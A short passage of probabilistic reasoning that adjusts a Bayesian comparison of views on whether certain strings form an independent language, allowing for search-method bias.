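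Multiplying the figures also assumes that the two findings are independent of each other if any one of the views is true. This is doubtful when both findings come from the same strings, because searches that start from human text favour human words. To allow for this, the probability of tracing under the independent-language view can be raised from 0.2 to 0.6. The first reader then ends with about 1, 84 and 16 percent, so allowing for the search method can by itself more than double the probability of an independent language.
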